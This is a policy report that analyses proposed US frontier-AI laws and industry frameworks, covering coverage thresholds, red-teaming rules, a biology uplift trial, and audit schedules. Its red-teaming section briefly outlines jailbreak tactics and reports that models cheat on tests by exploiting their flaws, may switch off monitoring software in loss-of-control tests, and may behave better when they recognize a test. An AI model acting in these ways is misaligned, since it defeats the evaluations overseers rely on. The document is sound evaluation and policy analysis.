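Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Amodei, according to the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) therefore seems to go too far in describing the response outside Anthropic as chilly. But the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which cites the same column. When Anthropic published its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in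 its dominance.

The suspicion is reasonable, even with support from other leading companies, because a rule that slows everyone down can protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar point about Amodei's September essay, his first on pacing. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei partly answers him in the November essay, which asks for binding law and says no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Whether such a law would entrench the leaders depends largely on whom it covers. If it exempts small companies, it gives the leaders little protection from new entrants, but its costs would still fall harder on a covered mid-sized rival than on Anthropic.

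A coalition that includes ARI and Public Citizen wants the government, rather than the companies, to set the standards. Its September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), also asks Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said AI would be a top priority.

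President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects vetoes and thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

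State law may be the hardest issue to agree on. Trump still wants a federal framework to replace state AI rules, but the three newest bills would leave stronger state laws in place. A Democratic Congress could therefore send him a bill that imposes duties he has resisted and doesn't set the uniform national rules he wants.

### Computing power, revenue and spending

In most of the proposals, the first test for whether a developer is covered is how much computing power it used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual threshold of 10^26. If later training adds another 10%, the total reaches about 1.06 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act counts that later training, as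 the state laws do, so it would cover this model.

Computing power is a poor indicator of whether a company can afford an auditor or compliance staff, so most proposals add a financial test. Revenue is easy to verify but only loosely related to danger. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws count all of a company's revenue, including its affiliates', so a bank that trained one very large model would meet the revenue test through its banking income.

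Spending on AI is a closer measure of what a company is trying to build, but it is harder to define. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts money attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It does not specify how much of a data center's cost to count when the company uses it both to train models and to serve customers. Counting security spending is also awkward, because a developer that has spent $950 million and then spends $60 million on security passes $1 billion and takes on heavier duties.

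| Proposal or law | Computing power | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10^26 | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Frontier developer: over $50 million in yearly revenue. Large: over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Frontier developer: none. Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months |
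| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10^26 | Frontier developer: none. Large: over $500 million in yearly revenue |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have exempted any developer with $50 million or less in yearly revenue. The July bill has no such exemption, so even a university could be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model. But its basic duties are light. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to write and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor each year, and very large ones would have to retain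 an independent verification organization.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The choice of tests produces some odd results, though few people would dispute his principle.

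### Three invented developers

Alder sells a coding assistant. The company has $600 million in yearly revenue, all from AI, and has spent $800 million on AI over the past 36 months. Training its largest model took 2 × 10^26 operations.

Birch is a research laboratory with no product. It earns $5 million a year from consulting and spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money on AI research. Its largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations.

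Cedar has found a way to train models with less computing power. It has $2 billion in yearly revenue from AI and has spent $4 billion on AI over 36 months. Its largest model took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train but performs about as well as Alder's.

| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
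| Birch | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
| Cedar | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

If Alder's revenue has been steady, it has taken in $1.8 billion over 36 months, which is 36 times the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a large developer. But its spending is $200 million below the bill's spending threshold, and a developer must meet both to be covered, so the federal law would not require Alder to have a framework or an audit. The July bill would also have displaced California's requirement that Alder publish and follow a framework, leaving Alder with fewer duties than it has today. Drafters could avoid this by setting the federal threshold no higher than the states', or by letting stricter state laws stand.

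Birch, by contrast, spends six times the FRONTIER Act's threshold but fails the revenue test because it has almost no revenue. That test presumably exists to spare young companies, but a company that can spend $6 billion in three years can afford an auditor. Anthropic's framework would cover Birch because it requires a developer to meet only one of the two financial tests.

Cedar falls outside both laws because of its efficiency. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover it, but would also cover companies whose models are now unremarkable, since models at 10^25 operations were at the frontier in about 2023. The financial tests would exempt small companies, but not a large company with an ordinary model.

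### When training gets cheaper

Cases like Cedar's will become more common if developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. In three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, below Anthropic's threshold as well.

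The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Yet the same clause would require the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do. The bill also requires a review every two years, but only of whether an increase is warranted.

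One argument for the restriction is that it stops a regulator from extending its reach to small companies without a vote in Congress. Cheaper hardware and inflation will also push more companies over fixed thresholds, including some whose models are well behind the frontier, and the Under Secretary could exempt them. The most capable models will probably keep using more computing power than any threshold now under discussion, so the law would still cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability.

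But companies that develop the ability later can also do harm. By then it may cost much less than $1 billion to build, and the developer may have fewer staff to test for it or guard the weights. Congress could easily take three years to respond, and the law would not cover those developers in the meantime. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" in the clause would let the regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it, and a minimum set in the statute could protect small companies. Congress could also let the regulator designate any model that matches covered models on agreed tests, regardless of the resources used to train it. This would bring Cedar under the law, but only after somebody had tested its model.

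The clause also refers to thresholds in subsections (l), (o) and (v) of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered paragraphs with no such subsections. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but correcting the references would make that unnecessary.

### Models that stay inside the company

The FRONTIER Act would cover anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun training one, even if they never release it. Large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and report catastrophic risks that arise from that use.

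Birch would have neither duty because it is not large. As under the state laws, it would not have to produce a release report either. The Secretary of Commerce could order Birch to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have little chance of learning about the risk before something went wrong. Unless an employee or investor spoke up, the first sign might be a critical incident report.

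Amodei's first principle would close much of this gap, because it would require developers to assess the risks when they begin training a model or using it internally. The September coalition letter also asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. For a laboratory like Birch, the thresholds matter as much as the duty, because a rule on internal use that applied only above a revenue threshold would miss the developers with the least reason to release their models.

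### Open-weight models

The July bill has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that posts weights online would have to produce the same report as one that sells access. If the developer had already released the model as a paid service, publishing the weights could count as a substantial modification and require a new report. The developer's framework would have to cover the security of nonpublic weights but not public ones, so the bill would not treat a deliberate release as a security failure.

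It is harder to tell whom the bill covers when someone downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them. The bill counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a university downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more, an addition of one part in 20,000. On one reading, the university has trained a frontier model and must publish a report when it shares the result. On another, only its own 10^22 operations count, and it would not have to publish one. Federal drafters should specify in the text which reading applies. The European Union's guidelines take a middle course: a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.

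The bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese laboratory whose model Americans download. If that laboratory had no staff or assets in the United States, a fine would be hard to collect, and no order could recall copies people had already made.

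## How to require red teaming before and after release

A law that said only "Developers shall red-team their models" would settle very little, even if it covered the right developers, because two employees could comply in an afternoon. The drafter has to specify which dangers to test for, which version of the model to test, how much effort to require, when to test, who does the testing, and what happens when a test goes badly.

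Four proposals differ widely on how to require red teaming. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would send frontier models to the Energy Department for testing. OpenAI's blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews provision by provision, would send them to CAISI. Anthropic (2026) would add an independent evaluator to the developer's own tests. Section 4 of the July FRONTIER Act would have large developers describe how they test.

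| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Loss of control, deception by the model, weaponization, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; misalignment; self-improvement | Biological weapons, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Catastrophic risks, judged by the developer's own thresholds |
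| Tester | Energy Department | Developer and CAISI | Developer and an independent evaluator | Developer, which describes its use of third parties |
| Access | Weights, code and training data on request | Not specified | The developer's most capable models and its unredacted reports | Not specified |
| Timing | Before release outside the company | Before public release | Results at release; a risk report every six months | Report before or at release; summary on internal use every three months |
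| After a bad result | A report to the developer | Developer publishes the finding and its response, and may release | Several options, up to a ban on further releases | Whatever the developer's framework provides |

A longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office also contains an evaluation program with mandatory participation, under nearly the same headings as Hawley and Blumenthal's.

### How testers run and score an exercise

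Testers start from a specific scenario because they can't score a question as broad as "Is this model dangerous?" Suppose the worry is that someone with ordinary computer skills could use a new model to break into a hospital's network. The testers build an imitation network and decide beforehand what counts as success, such as reaching the patient records. They then run the exercise in two ways.

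Testers measure the model's ability with its safeguards off. They give it tools for writing and running code, let it make many attempts, and improve their instructions as they learn what works. This is called elicitation, and a tester who does it badly will record a low score for a capable model. The score might be the share of attempts that reach the records or, if none do, the number of steps the model completed. Testers also read the logs to check whether the model reached the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test. This kind of cheating is common enough that NIST has a research post about it.

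With the safeguards on, the testers try to get past them. They might pose as security researchers, split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or write it in code. A technique that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. The useful measurements in this test are how many hours it took to find the first jailbreak, whether it works on every forbidden request or only one, and how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken.

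Both scores need a baseline, which is what the same people could do without the model. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, gives this baseline legal force by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A tester who shows that a model correctly explains a dangerous technique therefore also has to show that a search engine would not have done as well for the explanation to count as a catastrophic risk.

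### Which dangers to name

Biological and cyber dangers are the easiest to write into a statute because testers have some experience measuring them. Testers have less experience with chemical dangers but are gaining it. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October to help agencies judge the risk that models pose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

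Loss of control and automated AI research are harder to test for. To test for loss of control, testers can give a model a simulated office job with access to the software that monitors it, and see whether it switches the software off. To test for automated research, they can give it a research problem that took engineers a week and compare its results with theirs. But Khan points out that neither danger has an agreed method of measurement. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop methods for measuring self-improvement later, together with the companies whose models would be measured. Khan wants CAISI, as the public body, to keep the final say, because whoever writes the benchmark will in practice decide what counts as dangerous.

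The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes six sentences when a user asks for five arguably qualifies. The broad definition does little harm in this bill, which attaches no penalty to a bad score, but a law that used the same definition and added a power to block models could stop every model on the market. The bill also lists erosion of "healthy labor markets" as a risk, which no red team can observe before release.

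The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem with automated research, which its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. Speeding up AI development does not itself injure anyone, but Anthropic includes it as a danger because it could accelerate or amplify the other three. A reasonable compromise would be to set enforceable limits for biology and cyber now, and to require testing and disclosure for the other two until there are measurements that would hold up in court.

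### Which version, and how hard to try

A statute should require tests both with and without safeguards, because someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, and a customer may find a jailbreak after release. For an open-weight model, the tests should include a copy that the testers have fine-tuned to stop refusing requests, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

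Hawley and Blumenthal would give testers the most access. The Energy Department would have the model weights, so it could remove the safeguards itself instead of asking the developer for a version without them. It would also hold copies of the most valuable files in the industry. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI assess both capabilities and safeguards, but does not specify what access CAISI would get. Anthropic would give the evaluator access to the developer's most capable models, but would base the harshest consequences on the risk a model poses as deployed, taking its safeguards into account.

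How much effort to require is the choice that drafters most often leave out. The U.S. Senate bill bases its standard on attackers. Tests must "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques that the government expects in the real world, and red teams must have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. That standard will not go out of date, but testers cannot easily know when they have met it. A fixed number, such as 300 hours, is easy to check but will become outdated. Anthropic would make it a violation if the evaluator did not have enough time or access for a sound evaluation, which leaves room for dispute over what counts as "enough".

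A regulator could issue a rule each year setting the minimum hours of red teaming. Even without a minimum, a statute could require testers to report how many hours they spent, how many attempts they made, what tools they used and how far their best attack got. Finding no jailbreak in 2,000 hours is stronger evidence of security than finding none in 20.

### Before release, before internal use and afterwards

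Nearly all the proposals tie the main test to release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could apply earlier, because it counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a covered developer and requires covered developers to participate in its evaluation program. But its ban applies only to providing a model to people outside the company. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for testing before public release, and leaves "highly capable internal deployments" to periodic assessments by outside organizations. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to summarize the risks of internal use every three months, so a summary could arrive well after the use began.

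The argument for testing before internal use is that a model can do harm before it has any customers, since it may write code for the company's own systems or help train its successor. The argument against is that developers use unfinished models internally all the time, partly to find their faults, and a full test of each version would take longer than the version stays in use. A drafter could meet this objection by requiring a short test of cyber ability and the risk of loss of control before a model first gets broad access to company systems, and the full set of tests before release.

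Tests after release matter because a model can become more useful while its weights stay the same, as outside programmers build tools for it and users learn to get more out of it. The proposals mostly tie further review to changes the developer makes. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a substantial modification, such as a new feature. Anthropic adds a fixed schedule, with a risk report at least every six months. Of these, only a fixed schedule would catch a model that other people's work has made more dangerous.

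CAISI can already test some models after release without anyone's permission. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026. Open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, so a bad result would have come too late to withdraw it.

### Who tests, and what a bad result changes

Government testers have no sales to protect and can use classified information about real weapons programs, which a company's own staff mostly cannot see. Developers know their models better and can start earlier. Anthropic favors an outside evaluator, though choosing and paying one is difficult. Khan questions whether Congress needs a private industry of testers. Private assessors make sense when an agency has too much work, but there are roughly five frontier laboratories, and a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

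None of the four proposals requires a model to pass its tests before release. Hawley and Blumenthal's comes closest. A developer that refuses to participate or to hand over materials may not release its model and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that participates may release its model immediately, even if the model fails every test. This seems deliberate, since the program exists to gather evidence for Congress, the Energy Secretary must recommend a permanent system within 360 days, and the program ends after seven years.

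The bill also does not define when participation is complete. A developer could argue that it has complied once it hands over its files, while the department could argue that testing is still going on and hold a model back indefinitely without ever finding it dangerous. One sentence setting a deadline would prevent both readings.

OpenAI's blueprint explicitly limits CAISI to recommendations and leaves the decision to the developer, which must publish the findings and its response. If CAISI misses a statutory deadline, the developer may release without penalty. Khan's main criticism is that this rule "binds least" when the agency is most overloaded. She accepts that disclosure and later liability may be enough for most risks, but argues that they cannot undo a catastrophe. The blueprint's defenders can reply that an agency with a veto and no deadline could stop the whole industry if it were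 understaffed, or favor one company by testing its models first.

Anthropic's position is firmer in its chief executive's essay than in its framework. In June, Axios quoted Amodei as wanting releases "blocked or reversed" if models do not meet high safety standards. The framework offers lawmakers a range of options. In one, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
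- The evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Congress could restrain the agency by making it go to court first or by forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk. But the framework does not require the evaluator to finish before release, so a drafter who wants that requirement would have to add it.

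Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act does not make a model's release conditional on red teaming. Within 180 days, the new Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. A determined Under Secretary might use this power to require a certain amount of red teaming before release, but a developer would answer that the section requires only "information relating to how" it tests. If Congress wants actual tests, it would be safer to write that a large developer "shall test" each model and then list the conditions.

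### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how hard such testing is comes from a randomized trial at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on whether AI helped beginners do the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Such a trial measures "uplift", or how much access to a model changes what people can do.

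The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. After giving them four hours' training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) turned off.

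From June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring RNA. They received no instructions beyond the goal. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

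The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
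| Ahead at each of 22 tracked steps | 21 steps | 1 step |

The smaller results were more favorable to AI, whose users finished the cell task about six days sooner and got further in most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped somewhat or not at all, but it probably did not triple the chance of success.

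Participants with AI thought it less helpful at the end than near the start, while those without it became more certain that they were missing something. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although asking about a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious way to use the models.

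The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted in a companion survey that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the central tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial would have missed a real doubling of the odds of finishing about two times in three.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of test and reported a very different result. Novices solved biology problems on a computer, and those with AI did better than both the internet-only group and some experts. A statute that requires "a test of biological uplift" would let a developer choose the kind of test that gives the result it prefers.

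The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a team member writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researchers added two of them in August, but one arrived two weeks before the trial ended and the other four days before. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models. The trial is good evidence about beginners using the AI of mid-2025, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. It did not cover experts, the difficulty of obtaining materials, or people who had spent months learning to use the models well.

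### What a passed test proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and all fail. The true success rate could still be just under 1%, because even at 1% the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This may understate the risk, because it assumes that attackers will try the same sorts of things as the testers, and they may think of something better.

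A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If testers find a jailbreak, they can show it to a judge, and the developer can try to reproduce it. A law can therefore reasonably attach consequences to failure without treating a pass as proof that a model is safe. This distinction matters especially for any rule that would shield developers from liability if their models pass.

Many results will not clearly show whether a model is safe, and the burden of proof may then decide the case. In the novice trial, the data on the main measure are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or raising it 2.6 times. An agency that had to prove the model helps novices before blocking it would lose on these data, and so would a developer that had to prove its model does not double a novice's chances. If a statute lets an agency block "unsafe" models but does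 not say who bears the burden of proof, the courts will have to decide.

Regulators would also benefit from knowing how much uplift is too much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed opinion, but regulators have little else on which to base a threshold.

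Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. While models scored below biologists on a written test, a developer could use the result to argue that they were not yet dangerous. Then OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score on that test does not prove that a model is dangerous, as the novice trial showed, but developers can no longer use the test to argue that their models are safe. New benchmarks can also be expensive. METR puts two leading ones in biology at roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and most last only months before models beat them.

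The usual reply is to keep named tests out of the statute and let an agency replace them by rule. METR's contributor proposes a more specific plan. Developers would run quick benchmarks before each release, because they often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Separate teams would run large human trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predict anything. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The plan depends on being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, so it works for models that a company serves from its own computers but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

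Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, so good scores on loss-of-control tests deserve particular caution.

### Whether CAISI could run mandatory tests

At its current size, CAISI probably could not run these tests for every frontier release. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, while IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. One trial like the novice study would cost between an eighth and a fifth of CAISI's budget. According to NIST (2026), the team that assesses frontier models was not hiring as of September 30.

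The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged version would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Khan thinks the computing power for tests is fairly cheap, since testers run models without training them. The expensive parts are secure computers for classified work and experts who could earn far more in industry.

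Congress has shown some interest in funding the center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the center into law. According to FedScoop, he proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly how much the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

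OpenAI's blueprint deals with the shortage by starting mandatory evaluations only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise". Waiting until the agency can do the work is sensible, but the blueprint sets no date and names no one to decide when the center is ready. If the same law displaced state rules immediately, developers could spend years under neither state rules nor mandatory federal evaluations. Khan regards this as the blueprint's main hazard. Congress could fix it by keeping state rules in force until the center has completed a set number of evaluations.

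More money would not guarantee that anyone uses the results. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took Mythos and Fable offline in June. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which the President's advisers and several business leaders fought over. Also in June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House about reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A system that relies on publicity instead of a veto needs a law requiring the findings to be published, with dangerous details redacted.

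### One model under two laws

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a closed model called Juniper on May 18. Under the non-blocking law, based on OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI tests Juniper and the developer decides whether to release it. Under the blocking law, an independent evaluator tests it, and an agency can hold back the release if the evaluator finds a significant risk. The blocking law goes further than Anthropic's framework because the developer has to wait for the evaluator's report. Neither company proposes a testing period, so testers have 45 days in this example.

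| Date | Non-blocking law | Blocking law |
|---|---|---|
| March 8 | Developer's staff begin using Juniper | Same |
| April 1 | CAISI receives Juniper, with and without safeguards | Evaluator receives the same versions |
| April 24 | With safeguards off, Juniper breaks into a test network in 30% of attempts | Same |
| May 6 | Testers find a jailbreak that works on most cyber requests | Same |
| May 16 | CAISI recommends a stronger filter | Evaluator reports a significant risk; agency orders a hold |
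| May 18 | Developer releases Juniper, and publishes the finding and its reasons for disagreeing | Developer starts building the filter |
| June 8 | Developer may or may not have added a filter | Filter is ready; evaluator repeats the failed tests |
| June 22 | No further step required | Tests find no working jailbreak; agency lifts the hold |
| June 23 | Juniper has been on sale for five weeks | Developer releases Juniper |

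The developer loses 36 days of sales, and perhaps some customers to a rival, but the hold prevents anyone from using the May 6 jailbreak on the public version. If the evaluator was wrong about the risk, the public loses five weeks of a useful product, including any help it would have given people defending networks. An expedited court hearing could shorten a mistaken hold, but 36 days is already fast for a court.

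Now suppose the testers are short of staff and have not begun the biology tests by May 16. Under the non-blocking law, the developer still releases Juniper on May 18. Under the blocking law, the outcome depends on the statute's default when testers miss the deadline. If the default is approval, the agency loses its veto whenever it is too busy to finish the tests on time. If the default is refusal, Congress can stop releases across the industry by cutting the agency's budget. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as a middle course. A single 30-day extension would give the testers until June 15, and the agency would then have to allow the release or give a reason for stopping it.

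Under either law, the developer's staff have been using Juniper for ten weeks by the time anyone outside the company reports on it. Juniper could have tampered with its successor's code in March. Moving the full 45-day test to the start of internal use would delay the developer's own work for every candidate model, including those it later abandons. The short test before broad internal access, which the developer would have had to run on Juniper in the first week of March, would cause much less delay.

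## How outside auditors would be chosen, paid and supervised

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and a weekly review of what the filter blocked. An auditor would check that the filter ran and the reviews took place, mostly by reading logs and interviewing staff. A verifier would assess whether a determined biologist could get past the filter and whether weekly reviews are frequent enough. A company that had an excellent filter but skipped half its reviews could fail the audit and pass verification.

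As DLA Piper describes it, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to perform both "audits and assessments" twice a year, and this requirement would have expired after three years. The July FRONTIER Act drops the expiry date and separates the two jobs. Only very large developers, probably about five companies, would need an IVO in addition to the auditor who does the yearly audit.

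### The yearly audit

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the yearly auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor does not need a license. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, and to unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and take no notes.

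The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed its framework and explains any material departures. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". Accountants have those, but nobody has settled them for frontier AI, so a court would have little basis for deciding whether an audit was careless. A developer has one year from enactment both to publish its framework and to hire an auditor, so the first audit could cover a framework that is a few weeks old.

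Illinois's audit is similar to this one and also does not judge the safeguards, so no state yet requires what an IVO would do.

### The license and the calendar

An organization that wants to be an IVO would apply to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan. The plan would describe the organization's benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check them, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise.

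Each IVO would design its own assessment, subject to a minimum that the Under Secretary sets. This would allow methods to improve without an act of Congress, but a developer could also choose the IVO with the least demanding assessment.

Once hired, the IVO assesses the developer continuously, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. Here is how one year might go for an invented very large developer:

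| Date | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Auditor gives the developer the yearly compliance report | Once a year |
| February 14 | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | 30 days |
| March 1 | IVO sends its assessment to Commerce and the developer simultaneously | At least every six months |
| March 15 | Developer tells the IVO which fixes it has made or plans to make | 14 days |
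| March 22 | IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are enough | 7 days |
| March 31 | Developer reports to Commerce, with the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment | 30 days from March 1 |
| June 10 | IVO concludes that a new ability has overturned its March finding | Any time |
| June 13 | If catastrophe looks imminent, IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours |
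| June 17 | IVO sends a supplemental report to Commerce and the developer | 7 days |
| June 24 | Developer replies to the IVO | 7 days |
| July 1 | IVO gives its opinion on the reply | 7 days |
| July 8 | Developer sends Commerce its response and the opinion | 21 days from June 17 |
| September 1 | Latest date for the next regular assessment | Six months from March 1 |

The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

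The schedule is tight, but if the IVO concludes on March 22 that the fixes are inadequate, the developer reports this to Commerce, publishes a redacted assessment, and carries on. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading Commerce in its report, but none for leaving a recommended fix undone. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill does not list breaking those rules as a violation that carries a fine. Unless the danger is imminent, the main sanction is embarrassment. A drafter who wants stronger enforcement could require the developer to carry out each recommended fix or get Commerce's written permission not to.

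The list of violations needs correcting. It includes a subsection that merely lets state attorneys general sign up for copies of reports, and it leaves out the duties to keep records and to show the government the unredacted assessment.

Outside audits would not start quickly. If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of that year. If the first IVO with room for a client got its license on July 1, 2028, very large developers would have until July 1, 2029 to retain one, and the first assessment might not arrive until January 2030.

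### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

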